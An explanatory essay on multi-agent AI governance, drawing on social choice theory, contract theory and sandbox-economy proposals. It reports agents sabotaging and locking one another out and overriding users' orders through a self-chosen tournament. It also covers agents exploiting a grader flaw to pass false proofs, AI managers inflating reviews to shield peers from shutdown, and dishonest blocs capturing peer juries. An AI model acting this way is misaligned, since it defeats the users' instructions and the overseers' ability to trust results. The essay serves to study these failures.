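Before anyone can design rules for a group of agents, somebody has to choose the group's goal. But agents may also meet with conflicting orders that nobody has decided between. Anthropic set up such a case in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had orders to rewrite an application's Python backend, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Only one version could replace the original, so at most one agent could carry out its orders in full.

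Anthropic ran 120 episodes of four hours for each model. Agents of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. An episode could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop
- without a settlement, when time ran out

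With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They left apology notes, cleaned up the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some, Mythos 5 agents first won by force, then reversed what they had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that the ability to make peace does not simply grow with other abilities, and that more capable agents can use force sooner. Each episode used three copies of one model, and Mythos 5 agents may find it easy to make peace with agents that reason as they do. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat a rival that kept fighting.

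### A contest that replaced the users' orders

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to measure how well each version performed and keep the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed an objective test while expecting Rust to win it. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to seem to be choosing measures that suited it. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program and gave up on their users' instructions.

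A tournament does less damage than sabotage, and many people would consider it fair. But each user had asked for a particular language, not the best performer. The user who wanted TypeScript may have chosen it because the staff already knew it. If the Rust version answers requests fastest, the Go version is quickest to build, and the TypeScript version is easiest for the staff to read, then the choice of measure determines the winner. The agents had therefore chosen the group's aggregate goal themselves.

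Users could easily miss this, because a message saying that the agents had agreed on a test and finished the move to Rust would sound like good teamwork, even to the two users whose orders the agents had dropped.

### What the instructions left out

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to an agent that may know more or want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to a supervising agent and its helpers. The supervisor may not know what its helpers know (hidden information) or see what they do (hidden action). The agency loss is the gap between what the supervisor wanted and what it gets.

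Anthropic's experiment had three principals, which makes the problem harder. If the server ends up running Rust, the agency loss is zero for one user and total for the other two, so the group has no single loss to reduce. Closer monitoring would not help either, because the users' orders would conflict even if each agent followed its own orders perfectly.

The theory of incomplete contracts is more useful here, because an agent's instructions, like an employment contract, always leave something out. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that people can rarely write one, because they cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes too much effort, or no court could verify what happened. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate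 when they know more. In Anthropic's experiment, the instructions did not cover what to do if another agent was rewriting the same program.

People fill many such gaps without thinking about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and ignores a vase that appears in its path. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that law and custom add terms the contract does not mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could build a community's norms into an AI system, since the right action depends so much on context. Breaking the vase might be right, for example, if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. The two researchers instead want systems that can consult the norms around them, as people do.

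The agents that apologised and asked a person to decide did something like this. Those that held a tournament also borrowed a human norm, fair competition, but they applied it to a choice their users had already made.

Rewards can widen these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach less creatively, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, it is easy to check whether an agent has finished rewriting a program, but hard to measure whether it respected other people's work. Training that rewards only finished programs could make conflicts worse, and a weaker reward for finishing might produce better behaviour overall.

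No contract covers everything, so it matters who has the right to decide the rest. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) credits this point about control rights to the economist Oliver Hart. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to do so in practice. The users had formal authority over the choice of language, but the agents had real authority because they had the access and knew about the conflict. In the tournament, the agents in effect renegotiated their users' contracts without the users.

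### Consistent agents and an inconsistent group

A person with authority over all three agents could have filled the gap by naming a language. Where nobody has that authority, a vote could decide instead, but a group that votes can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a new version of a program. They all accept the same rule, which is to release it if it is both correct and needed, and otherwise to hold it back.

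| | Correct? | Needed? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the agents hold that the version is correct, most hold that it is needed, and all agree that a version that is both should be released. Yet most vote against releasing it. Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general form the discursive dilemma. Each agent can answer the first two questions in four ways, so three agents can answer in 64 ways, and six of those (about 9%) produce the contradiction.

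A group can also contradict itself over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit which answers are consistent. Agents that work on a project for weeks and treat each vote as settled could face the same problem.

Changing the majority needed does not solve the problem. List and Pettit considered rules that meet three conditions:

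- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so the verdict on each depends only on who accepts that proposition.

They proved that no such rule can always give the group a set of judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. For each proposition, a complete set accepts either the proposition or its negation.

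In the proof for three agents, members have equal weight and the rule treats propositions alike, so whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many agents accept it. In the table, two agents accept "correct", two accept "needed", and two accept "not both correct and needed". The group must therefore accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both correct and needed", so it must accept that the version is both, which contradicts its refusal to accept that the version is correct.

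### Arrow's theorem

Rankings cause a similar problem. Suppose the three users in Anthropic's experiment rank the languages like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
| User 2 | Go | TypeScript | Rust |
| User 3 | TypeScript | Rust | Go |

Two of the three users prefer Rust to Go, two prefer Go to TypeScript, and two prefer TypeScript to Rust. This cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, leaves the group without a favourite. If the users hold a knockout vote, the language that sits out the first round wins. For example, if TypeScript sits out, Rust beats Go and then loses to TypeScript. Whoever arranges the rounds therefore chooses the language, just as the choice of measure could decide the agents' tournament.

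The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, state the theorem for a group with at least two members and at least three options. A rule has to turn the members' rankings into a group ranking that can compare any two options and contains no cycles. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can always do this while meeting four conditions:

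- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank those two options.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose preferences always become the group's preferences.

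Arrow's theorem and the theorem about judgments both assume a rule that settles each comparison or proposition separately, though neither theorem follows simply from the other. Both hold even when everyone reports honestly, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who misreport what they want.

Groups can still agree on a goal in many cases, such as when all three users prefer Rust. Even if every ranking is equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings for three users and three languages produce a cycle. But the theorem rules out a method that works every time, so a designer can't just define a group's goal as whatever its members want. That definition will sometimes have no answer unless the designer gives up one of the conditions.

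### What each way out costs

The simplest solution is to have one principal. If all three users work for the same company, their manager can choose Rust and end the conflict, but the users' wishes then count only as far as the manager considers them. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which one person decides only when the group's votes contradict each other, and members can appeal. If the users work for different companies, though, there may be no one with authority over all of them.

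The group could instead answer its questions in a set order, with earlier answers binding later ones. In the release example, if the group votes first on "correct" and then on "needed", it must release the program. If it votes on "correct" and then on "release", it must conclude that the program is not needed, though two of the three agents think it is. Members will have reason to fight over the order, since the result depends on it.

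Premise-based voting is an order of priority that always puts the reasons first. The group votes on whether the program is correct and needed, then applies the rule. The group can then explain its decision, but members may disagree about which questions count as reasons. The method can also lead the group to do something that every member opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device works, and most think they can afford it. Premise-based voting would therefore make them buy the device, even though all three oppose buying it because each rejects a different one of these claims.

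A group can also avoid contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. With k questions, it accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. "Correct", "needed" and "both" are three questions, so an answer needs more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the members then disagree with any one accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Since that member's answers are consistent, the group's accepted answers are too. But the group may fail to decide. In the release example, no answer has more than two of the three votes, so the group decides nothing. Under this rule, Anthropic's agents would have left the Python program as it was, which none of their users wanted.

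Discussion might bring the members' views closer together, and they don't have to agree completely for majority voting to be consistent. It is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The group then adopts the judgments of the member in the middle. But discussion between language models may not help much. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports on 1,980 discussions by groups of five agents about 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents followed the procedures of good discussion as well as people do, but their joint reasoning improved only slightly. Most of the gains were on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones, where a group is likely to need them most.

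Bargaining takes into account how much each member cares, which rankings leave out. Suppose a Rust version is worth $900 to the first user, and the other two would each gain $300 from their own language. The first user can pay the others $350 each and still gain $200. The other two receive more than their own languages were worth to them, and all three do better than if nobody's order succeeds. But users with more money will get their way more often, and each user has a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by conceding. The terms also depend on what happens if talks fail, so an agent that could lock the others out can demand more. The agents may also make deals that their users would never have authorised, and somebody has to enforce whatever they agree.

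### When a group counts as an agent

The employees' vote helps explain how a group can have a view of its own. Nobody could predict their decision by asking each of them whether to buy the device, because all three would say no. If the group keeps to the decision and acts on it, we can explain its actions only by looking at its rules as well as its members.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions even if its managers disagree about what its goals should be. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. List treats workers on strike as individual agents, even though they coordinate and produce a joint effect.

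By this standard, Anthropic's three agents were not a group agent while they were fighting, because three separate goals explain their behaviour better than one. After a tournament, they shared a result and a plan to keep the winner, and they had the means to carry it out. They were then closer to being a group agent, and their plan conflicted with the orders of two of the three users.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to measure this. They treat a group as one agent if assuming that it rationally pursues a goal lets us predict its behaviour, including how it responds to changes. They tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and its citizens gained from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world's total. They changed the citizens'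 preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a simple prediction that nothing would change.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

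The simulated countries behaved much like single agents under median voting and under VCG payments, which charge people for the effect of their votes on others, but not when a random citizen decided. How closely a country resembles an agent therefore depends on its voting rule as well as its citizens. The result for random choice is harder to interpret, because chance makes any prediction difficult. The simulation used simple, invented preferences, so the figures show that the method can work rather than how real countries or AI agents behave.

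### Why aligning every member is not enough

An agent is aligned with its principal if it does what the principal wants. Better alignment would presumably have kept Anthropic's agents from sabotaging one another, since their users are very unlikely to have wanted that, but it would not have settled which language they should use.

The release example shows that the gap remains even when all the agents serve the same company and report honestly. The release goes ahead if the agents vote on the premises, but not if they vote on the conclusion. We can write the group's decision as F(x₁, x₂, x₃), where each x is one agent's judgments and F is the rule that combines them. Somebody still has to choose F, even though better training can improve the judgments.

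A group can also have incentives that none of its parts has. One example is a common learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor picks the actions that the critic rates highest, so neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the pair acts like one agent that maximises the reward. In their analysis, a standard test shows that the pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings although neither part does, so checking each part separately would miss that incentive.

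Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their own principals can produce a poor result for everyone, as happened in Anthropic's job queue.

The best reply is to give all the agents the same broad goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding an AI system for the business's overall results as well as for its own narrow task, which they compare to selling the firm to the agent. Three agents working towards the company's overall success would have had a good reason to stop fighting and ask which language the company needed. A shared goal might well prevent most conflicts within a single company, although agents that share one can still disagree about the facts, as they do in the release example.

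It helps much less when agents work for rival companies or for the public. Somebody must first combine many people's wishes into one goal, which raises Arrow's problem again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that individual preferences are not enough to define a coherent goal for society, which must also judge collectively which values to pursue.

Anthropic concludes that making agents more intelligent or aligning each one does not by itself make them coordinate. Its results are somewhat more encouraging, since truces were far more common with Mythos 5 than with the older models. But a truce can end a fight without giving the users what they want. In a case as simple as this one, each agent's instructions could tell it to stop and ask a named person if it finds another agent with conflicting orders. All three sets of instructions would have to name the same person.

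## One hundred research agents whose rules were not enforced

Telling agents to ask a person for help is useful only if somebody answers. In a Google DeepMind experiment published in September 2026, about a quarter of the agents objected when others cheated. Some of them complained to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Clark (2026) quotes at length in *Import AI 472*. To see how a large group of agents would collaborate, they gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but each had the persona of a specialist in a randomly chosen field of mathematics, according to the technology site tbreak.

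### Thirty-four false solutions in 27 minutes

The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system put it in the library for every agent to study and closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got the credit. The prompt ordered the agents to submit only genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get round the grader would earn "zero credit", but only the grader enforced that order.

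The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. Within 27 minutes, the group had used false proofs to pass the other 34 problems. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, but the flaw was in the grader that the researchers had built around Lean, so the episode does not cast doubt on Lean proofs in general.

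The pace of the false solutions alone could have raised suspicion. The agents had produced a real solution every 92 seconds on average, but the false ones came every 48 seconds, even though the remaining problems were probably harder.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
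| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The 14% of agents who used the flaw to cheat were more than a third of the 38% who knew about it. The other 62% didn't know about the flaw, so their honesty doesn't show what they would have done if they had.

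### Why some agents changed their minds

The converts had two main reasons. They saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The cheats were also closing problems before honest agents could prove them. Suppose an agent began an honest proof of one of the 34 remaining problems at 12:15, while the cheats closed problems at a steady rate in random order. The problem had a 63% chance of still being open after ten minutes and a 26% chance after 20. A proof that took half an hour was certain to earn nothing. One agent tried to beat the cheats with honest proofs but gave up after they repeatedly closed the problems first.

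The threatened penalty was also weak. If an agent caught cheating only loses the credit for that problem, it does better by cheating whenever its chance of escaping detection is higher than its chance of earning the credit honestly. An agent with a 2% chance of proving a famous conjecture honestly would gain by cheating even if the grader caught 97% of attempts. If the agent would also lose the credit for one earlier proof, a grader that caught only half of all cheats would deter it.

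Incentives don't explain everything, though. The agents who knew about the flaw were all in the same race, yet more of them objected than used it.

### Objectors without authority

An agent called prover-beta worked out what had happened by checking the library. It privately warned three other agents, filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Prover-rho tested the flaw privately, declined to use it, denounced the cheating on the public board, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed fixes to the grader.

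None of this saved any of the problems. The agents couldn't challenge a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. They could only tell others, and the organisers weren't reading the channel for complaints. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents recognised the wrongdoing but had no way to correct it.

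Even if a person had been reading the complaints, they might have acted too late. If they had taken ten minutes to understand the first report and confirm the flaw, the grader would have accepted about 12 more false proofs. The organisers would have needed a way to pause the grader at the first credible complaint and investigate afterwards. Public warnings are also risky, because a post explaining how some agents are cheating shows other agents how to do it.

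The agents might not have dissented. Paglieri and colleagues contrast their dissent with cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts one such case, the break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 OpenAI agents joined without orders from any person.

### How the library spread a bad method

The library was meant to spread good ideas, and it spread the cheat in the same way. Agents looking for useful techniques found false proofs, worked out how those proofs had got past the grader and copied the method into their own notes. The system added whatever the grader accepted, so a false proof looked as credible as a real one. The cheat may even have had an advantage over honest methods, because the same trick might work on problems in different fields, whereas a good argument about prime numbers is of little use in geometry.

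The grader's approval also replaced the goal in the agents' instructions. Paglieri and colleagues had asked for genuine proofs, but the system gave credit for accepted ones. For the first 57 minutes, this made no visible difference. By the end, the group had a perfect score of 71, but only 37 of the accepted proofs (52%) were genuine. In the terms used earlier for groups, accepted submissions had become its aggregate goal, though its principals had forbidden the method used to get the fake proofs accepted and 86% of its members never used it. The other 14% would have lost a vote, but the agents were racing to solve a fixed set of problems, and this minority took all the remaining ones.

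A group can therefore break a rule that most of its members keep. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group need not share the safety properties of its members. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that even a group of well-aligned agents can do harm when they share a limited resource. DeepMind's experiment is weaker evidence for this second claim, because the agents that cheated were plainly disobeying their instructions.

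The split also counts against the suggestion by Imas and colleagues that copies of one model can all pursue the same objective. These 100 agents had the same model and the same order, but they still divided into cheats, objectors and agents that didn't notice. Differences in their personas and in when they made the discovery may have been enough to divide them. But DeepMind gave credit to whichever agent submitted first, so the agents had something like the separate careers that divide people in a firm. Copies that shared one score might have divided less.

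The Next Web reports that the same split appeared in independent runs, so it was not limited to one run. But repeating a run with the same model, problems and grader can't show how often other agents would cheat. The setting may also have shaped the protests. The prompts presented the agents as peers at a scientific conference, and the model's training text presumably contains many arguments about research fraud. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test its alignment, and an agent may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

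Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested more directly whether rule-breaking spreads, in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 submissions. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) describes programming exercises that included a defective automatic test. Vaid told the agents not to bypass the test but allowed them to report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen another agent's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose shared records held only legitimate work. This is good evidence that seeing successful cheating causes more cheating, which DeepMind's single sequence of events could only suggest.

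The models differed a lot. In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted shortcut, it noticed that the test was broken, so we can't assume DeepMind's percentages are typical of AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds after Vaid planted a violation, and warnings from agents that kept the rule limited the spread. Warnings can evidently help if they arrive early enough, but agents in DeepMind's run had both the warnings and a method that finished the job in 27 minutes.

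### What agents can check for each other

Agents can do much of the work of finding violations by monitoring each other. Twenty-four of the hundred agents noticed the fraud and objected without being told to look for it, and some diagnosed the flaw precisely. Human supervisors could hardly have read 100 agents' proofs and messages that quickly. The open channels that spread the cheat also let agents notice it, so hiding the agents' work from one another would have removed the objectors' evidence. Hiding the work might not have prevented the damage, because the agent that found the flaw might have closed many of the problems by itself. A library that held back each new proof until it was checked a second time would have slowed the copying and kept the evidence.

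Peer monitoring is a poor substitute for a reliable test of the result. Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the grader would not have been enough, because they expect agents to keep finding new flaws faster than people can fix them. This seems too pessimistic for mathematics, where a strict checker can establish whether a proof is valid. Services such as *Eureka* (2026) send every submission to an independent checker. Their argument is stronger for market research or software design, where no program can settle whether the work is good.

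Supervisors also can't rely on agents to report each other. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, as managers of other agents. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the managers might inflate a review if a bad one could get the other agent shut down. Dawn Song, who led the study, warned that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if a monitor protects its peers. But Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics attribute the results to the experiment's setup. DeepMind's objectors were less protective, and several demanded penalties for the cheats. The objectors were also competing with the cheats, which may be the more important difference.

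One remedy is to separate the judges from the agents they judge, as Anthropic did by having another agent rule on each software flaw. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a system in which research agents apply for resources and never exchange messages with the judges. This removes the obvious way to collude, but it also means applicants can't answer an unfair review. The paper adds that pricing agents manage to collude without communicating, so blocking messages doesn't rule out collusion. Review can still be worthwhile. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, 16 agents with lead investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more original findings than independent agents with the same budget.

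### When the objectors can act

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents the power to enforce rules, which the first group lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again used 100 agents and 71 problems, mostly with newer Gemini 4 models, and ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. Without tools for enforcing rules, 44% to 50% of the accepted proofs were false, close to the 48% in the first experiment. With the tools, the agents retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

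This supports the earlier diagnosis, because newer models without authority failed about as badly as the old one had. But rejecting bad work does not always prevent it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 59 of 172 agents broke the rule even though an AI reviewer turned down almost every improper solution. Their employer would avoid almost all the false results but still pay for the wasted work.

The authority to impose sanctions also gave dishonest agents a reason to seize it. When a coordinated bloc made up about half of DeepMind's group, it could take over the peer juries that decided on sanctions and use them to expel honest agents. To see why the bloc's size matters so much, suppose the system draws each jury at random from a large group, a majority of jurors decides, and bloc members always vote together.

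| Bloc's share of the group | Chance it controls a jury of 5 | Chance it controls a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect an honest majority, but they also give a dishonest majority more power. A dishonest bloc can also grow stronger with each case, because every honest agent it expels raises its share of the next jury. This danger is greater for agents than for people, because an owner can add copies of an agent to the group, and a flaw that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all.

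Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted these takeovers better. But if the ordinary members chose an independent jury, a dishonest majority would control that choice too. Someone outside the group has to appoint the jurors, decide what they may punish and replace them if they fail. Paglieri and colleagues want agents to help make such rules, with harsher sanctions for repeated offences, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources.

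Juries also need a way to establish the facts. In these experiments, anyone could inspect a disputed proof and show that it was false. Jurors deciding whether another agent had cut corners on a market report would have to rely on judgment, and if they all ran on the same model, they might overlook the same fault.

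## Sandbox economies as a way to govern agents through market design

In both of DeepMind's experiments, the researchers ran the whole group and could have shut it down. Nobody will be in that position when agents from thousands of companies deal with one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian government report, warns that such dealings can go wrong in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed sandbox economies, which are markets for agents kept partly or wholly separate from the human economy. The market's rules would then provide some of the control that an owner has inside a company.

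### Why general intelligence might first appear in a network

The proposal starts from a prediction by Tomašev and colleagues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call such a network a patchwork AGI. One forerunner of this idea is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, published in 2019. He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many specialized AI services working together rather than from one all-purpose agent.

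Their first argument is that AI skills are uneven. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around the model, which often makes them better at one kind of work and worse at others. If agents can find and hire one another, they can make up for each other's weaknesses. Their second argument is that few customers will pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

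The network might improve gradually, or suddenly if somebody releases an orchestrator that is much better at assigning tasks to agents. Its growth would depend on the cost of connecting agents. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents use tools and talk to each other, could bring that cost close to zero, and the network might then spread faster than anyone could build safeguards.

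A developer can test a model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for these signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general.
- Its best groups complete harder and harder tasks.
- New collaborations quickly produce new kinds of ability.
- Some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

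The first sign is ambiguous unless the group is compared with a single agent on the same budget. OpenAI's agents solved a problem in four days that one agent might have solved in a year, so a monitor could mistake extra spending for a new ability. This ambiguity matters less for safety, because a network that can do something dangerous is a threat even if a single model could have done it on a smaller budget.

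The clusters might form too quickly for anyone to react. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models agents that meet in pairs and do best when one goes ahead and the other gives way, so they benefit from settled roles. Roles begin to form when the product of four quantities exceeds 1: how long an agent's identity lasts, how well it interprets signals, how accurately signals reach it, and how strong the shared conventions are. A market where the product is 0.9 would show no roles, but they would begin to form if any one quantity rose by 20%. Depending on the conventions, roles then appear one after another or many at once.

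Puelma Touzel calculates that a platform could detect in advance which of these was coming and change its design to prevent it. Simulations support the theory, but nobody knows how well it fits real agents. It still points to a conflict in the proposal, because overseers need agents to have lasting identities in order to hold them responsible, and those identities also help agents coordinate.

### Why one model might still be enough

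The case for a patchwork weakens as single models improve. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that took people three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves fewer gaps for other agents to fill. Genewein and colleagues add that specialisation in today's collectives is "often superficial". The specialists may be copies of one general model with different prompts, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

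Falling prices also weaken the argument about cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a general model does a job for $1.00, a specialist does it for $0.20, and finding and checking the specialist costs $0.05. Hiring the specialist saves $0.75. After two years at that rate, the general model costs about six cents and the specialist about one. The five-cent difference only covers finding and checking the specialist, so the saving disappears unless those also become cheaper.

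A network could still offer things that no model can supply by itself, such as a company's private records, permission to use a laboratory or control of a robot in the right place. The proposal also doesn't depend on the prediction. If single models reach general intelligence first, many copies with different owners will still trade with one another, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their safeguards for that case too.

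### Planned and spontaneous economies

*Virtual Agent Economies*, which an overlapping DeepMind team published in September 2025, classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is planned if somebody builds it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it forms as people adopt agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
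|---|---|---|
| Planned | A market whose operator chooses and monitors its links to the outside | A closed market for experiments |
| Spontaneous | Agents simply join the existing economy | Barriers that arise by chance, for example because people and agents find it hard to trade |

The DeepMind team expects an agent economy to emerge spontaneously and be permeable unless people act to prevent it. No single company can change this, because permeability depends on what everyone does. A company that connects its agents to real markets keeps the profit, but everyone shares the risk of a crash.

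The 2010 "flash crash" illustrates the danger. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes how a large automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs, and US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, might keep a similar crash inside the sandbox.

A completely sealed market would be useless, however, because its agents could deliver nothing to anyone outside. Every channel that makes the market valuable can also let harm out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. They therefore favour a planned market with a limited number of monitored channels.

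### Four layers of defence

They don't expect any single safeguard to work every time, so they propose four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make safe behaviour pay and limit the damage agents can do | Charges, bonds, permanent records, automatic pauses |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests for resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent |
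| Monitoring | Find problems that the rules did not foresee | Live tracking, trained human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Hold people responsible and stop any group from gaining too much power | Liability, insurance, limits on concentration, international standards |

Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of harmful acts. If the layers fail independently, one harmful act in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if the agents, the automated monitors and the judges all run on similar models, they may share blind spots. If 2% of harmful acts exploit a weakness common to every layer, at least one in 50 gets through, which is 200 times as many. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on how different they are.

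### One purchase in a sandbox economy

Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants to buy arrival forecasts for 100 shipments from another company's agent. Before either agent can trade, its owner must register it. The market gives each agent a digital identity that others can't forge and links that identity to the owner's legal name. Each agent also has to pass safety tests. The forecasting agent registers as a data analyst, so the market lets it use only the tools and records that role needs.

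The forecaster then presents its credentials, such as a signed statement from another marketplace that it has completed 500 sales. The wholesaler's agent can check that the signature is genuine, but the statement is only as reliable as the marketplace that issued it.

The two agents agree on a price of $200. They pay a tiny tax on each message, which discourages agents from flooding the market with offers. If the forecaster stores its results in a shared database, it pays a fee that rises the more those results duplicate existing entries, because duplicates make the database worse for everyone else.

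The forecaster also deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If the overseer catches one in five invented forecasts, a forecaster with a $500 bond loses an average of $100 for each forecast it invents. That would deter a forecaster that saves $60 by making up the dates, but not one that saves $150.

A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, holds the $200 until the work is done. It can check that 100 forecasts arrived by noon but not whether they are any good, so Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI judge that reads the work and passes or fails it. The market records the agents' actions and the verdict in a ledger that agents can add to but not alter.

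Automatic limits apply throughout. If agents suddenly start trading much faster, or one group takes over most of the computing power, a circuit breaker raises their charges or slows them down. In an emergency it pauses all non-essential activity. A simple limit on price rises would have stopped a case from 2011 that Baronchelli describes, in which two booksellers' pricing programs kept raising their prices in response to each other until one listed a biology textbook for about $23.7 million.

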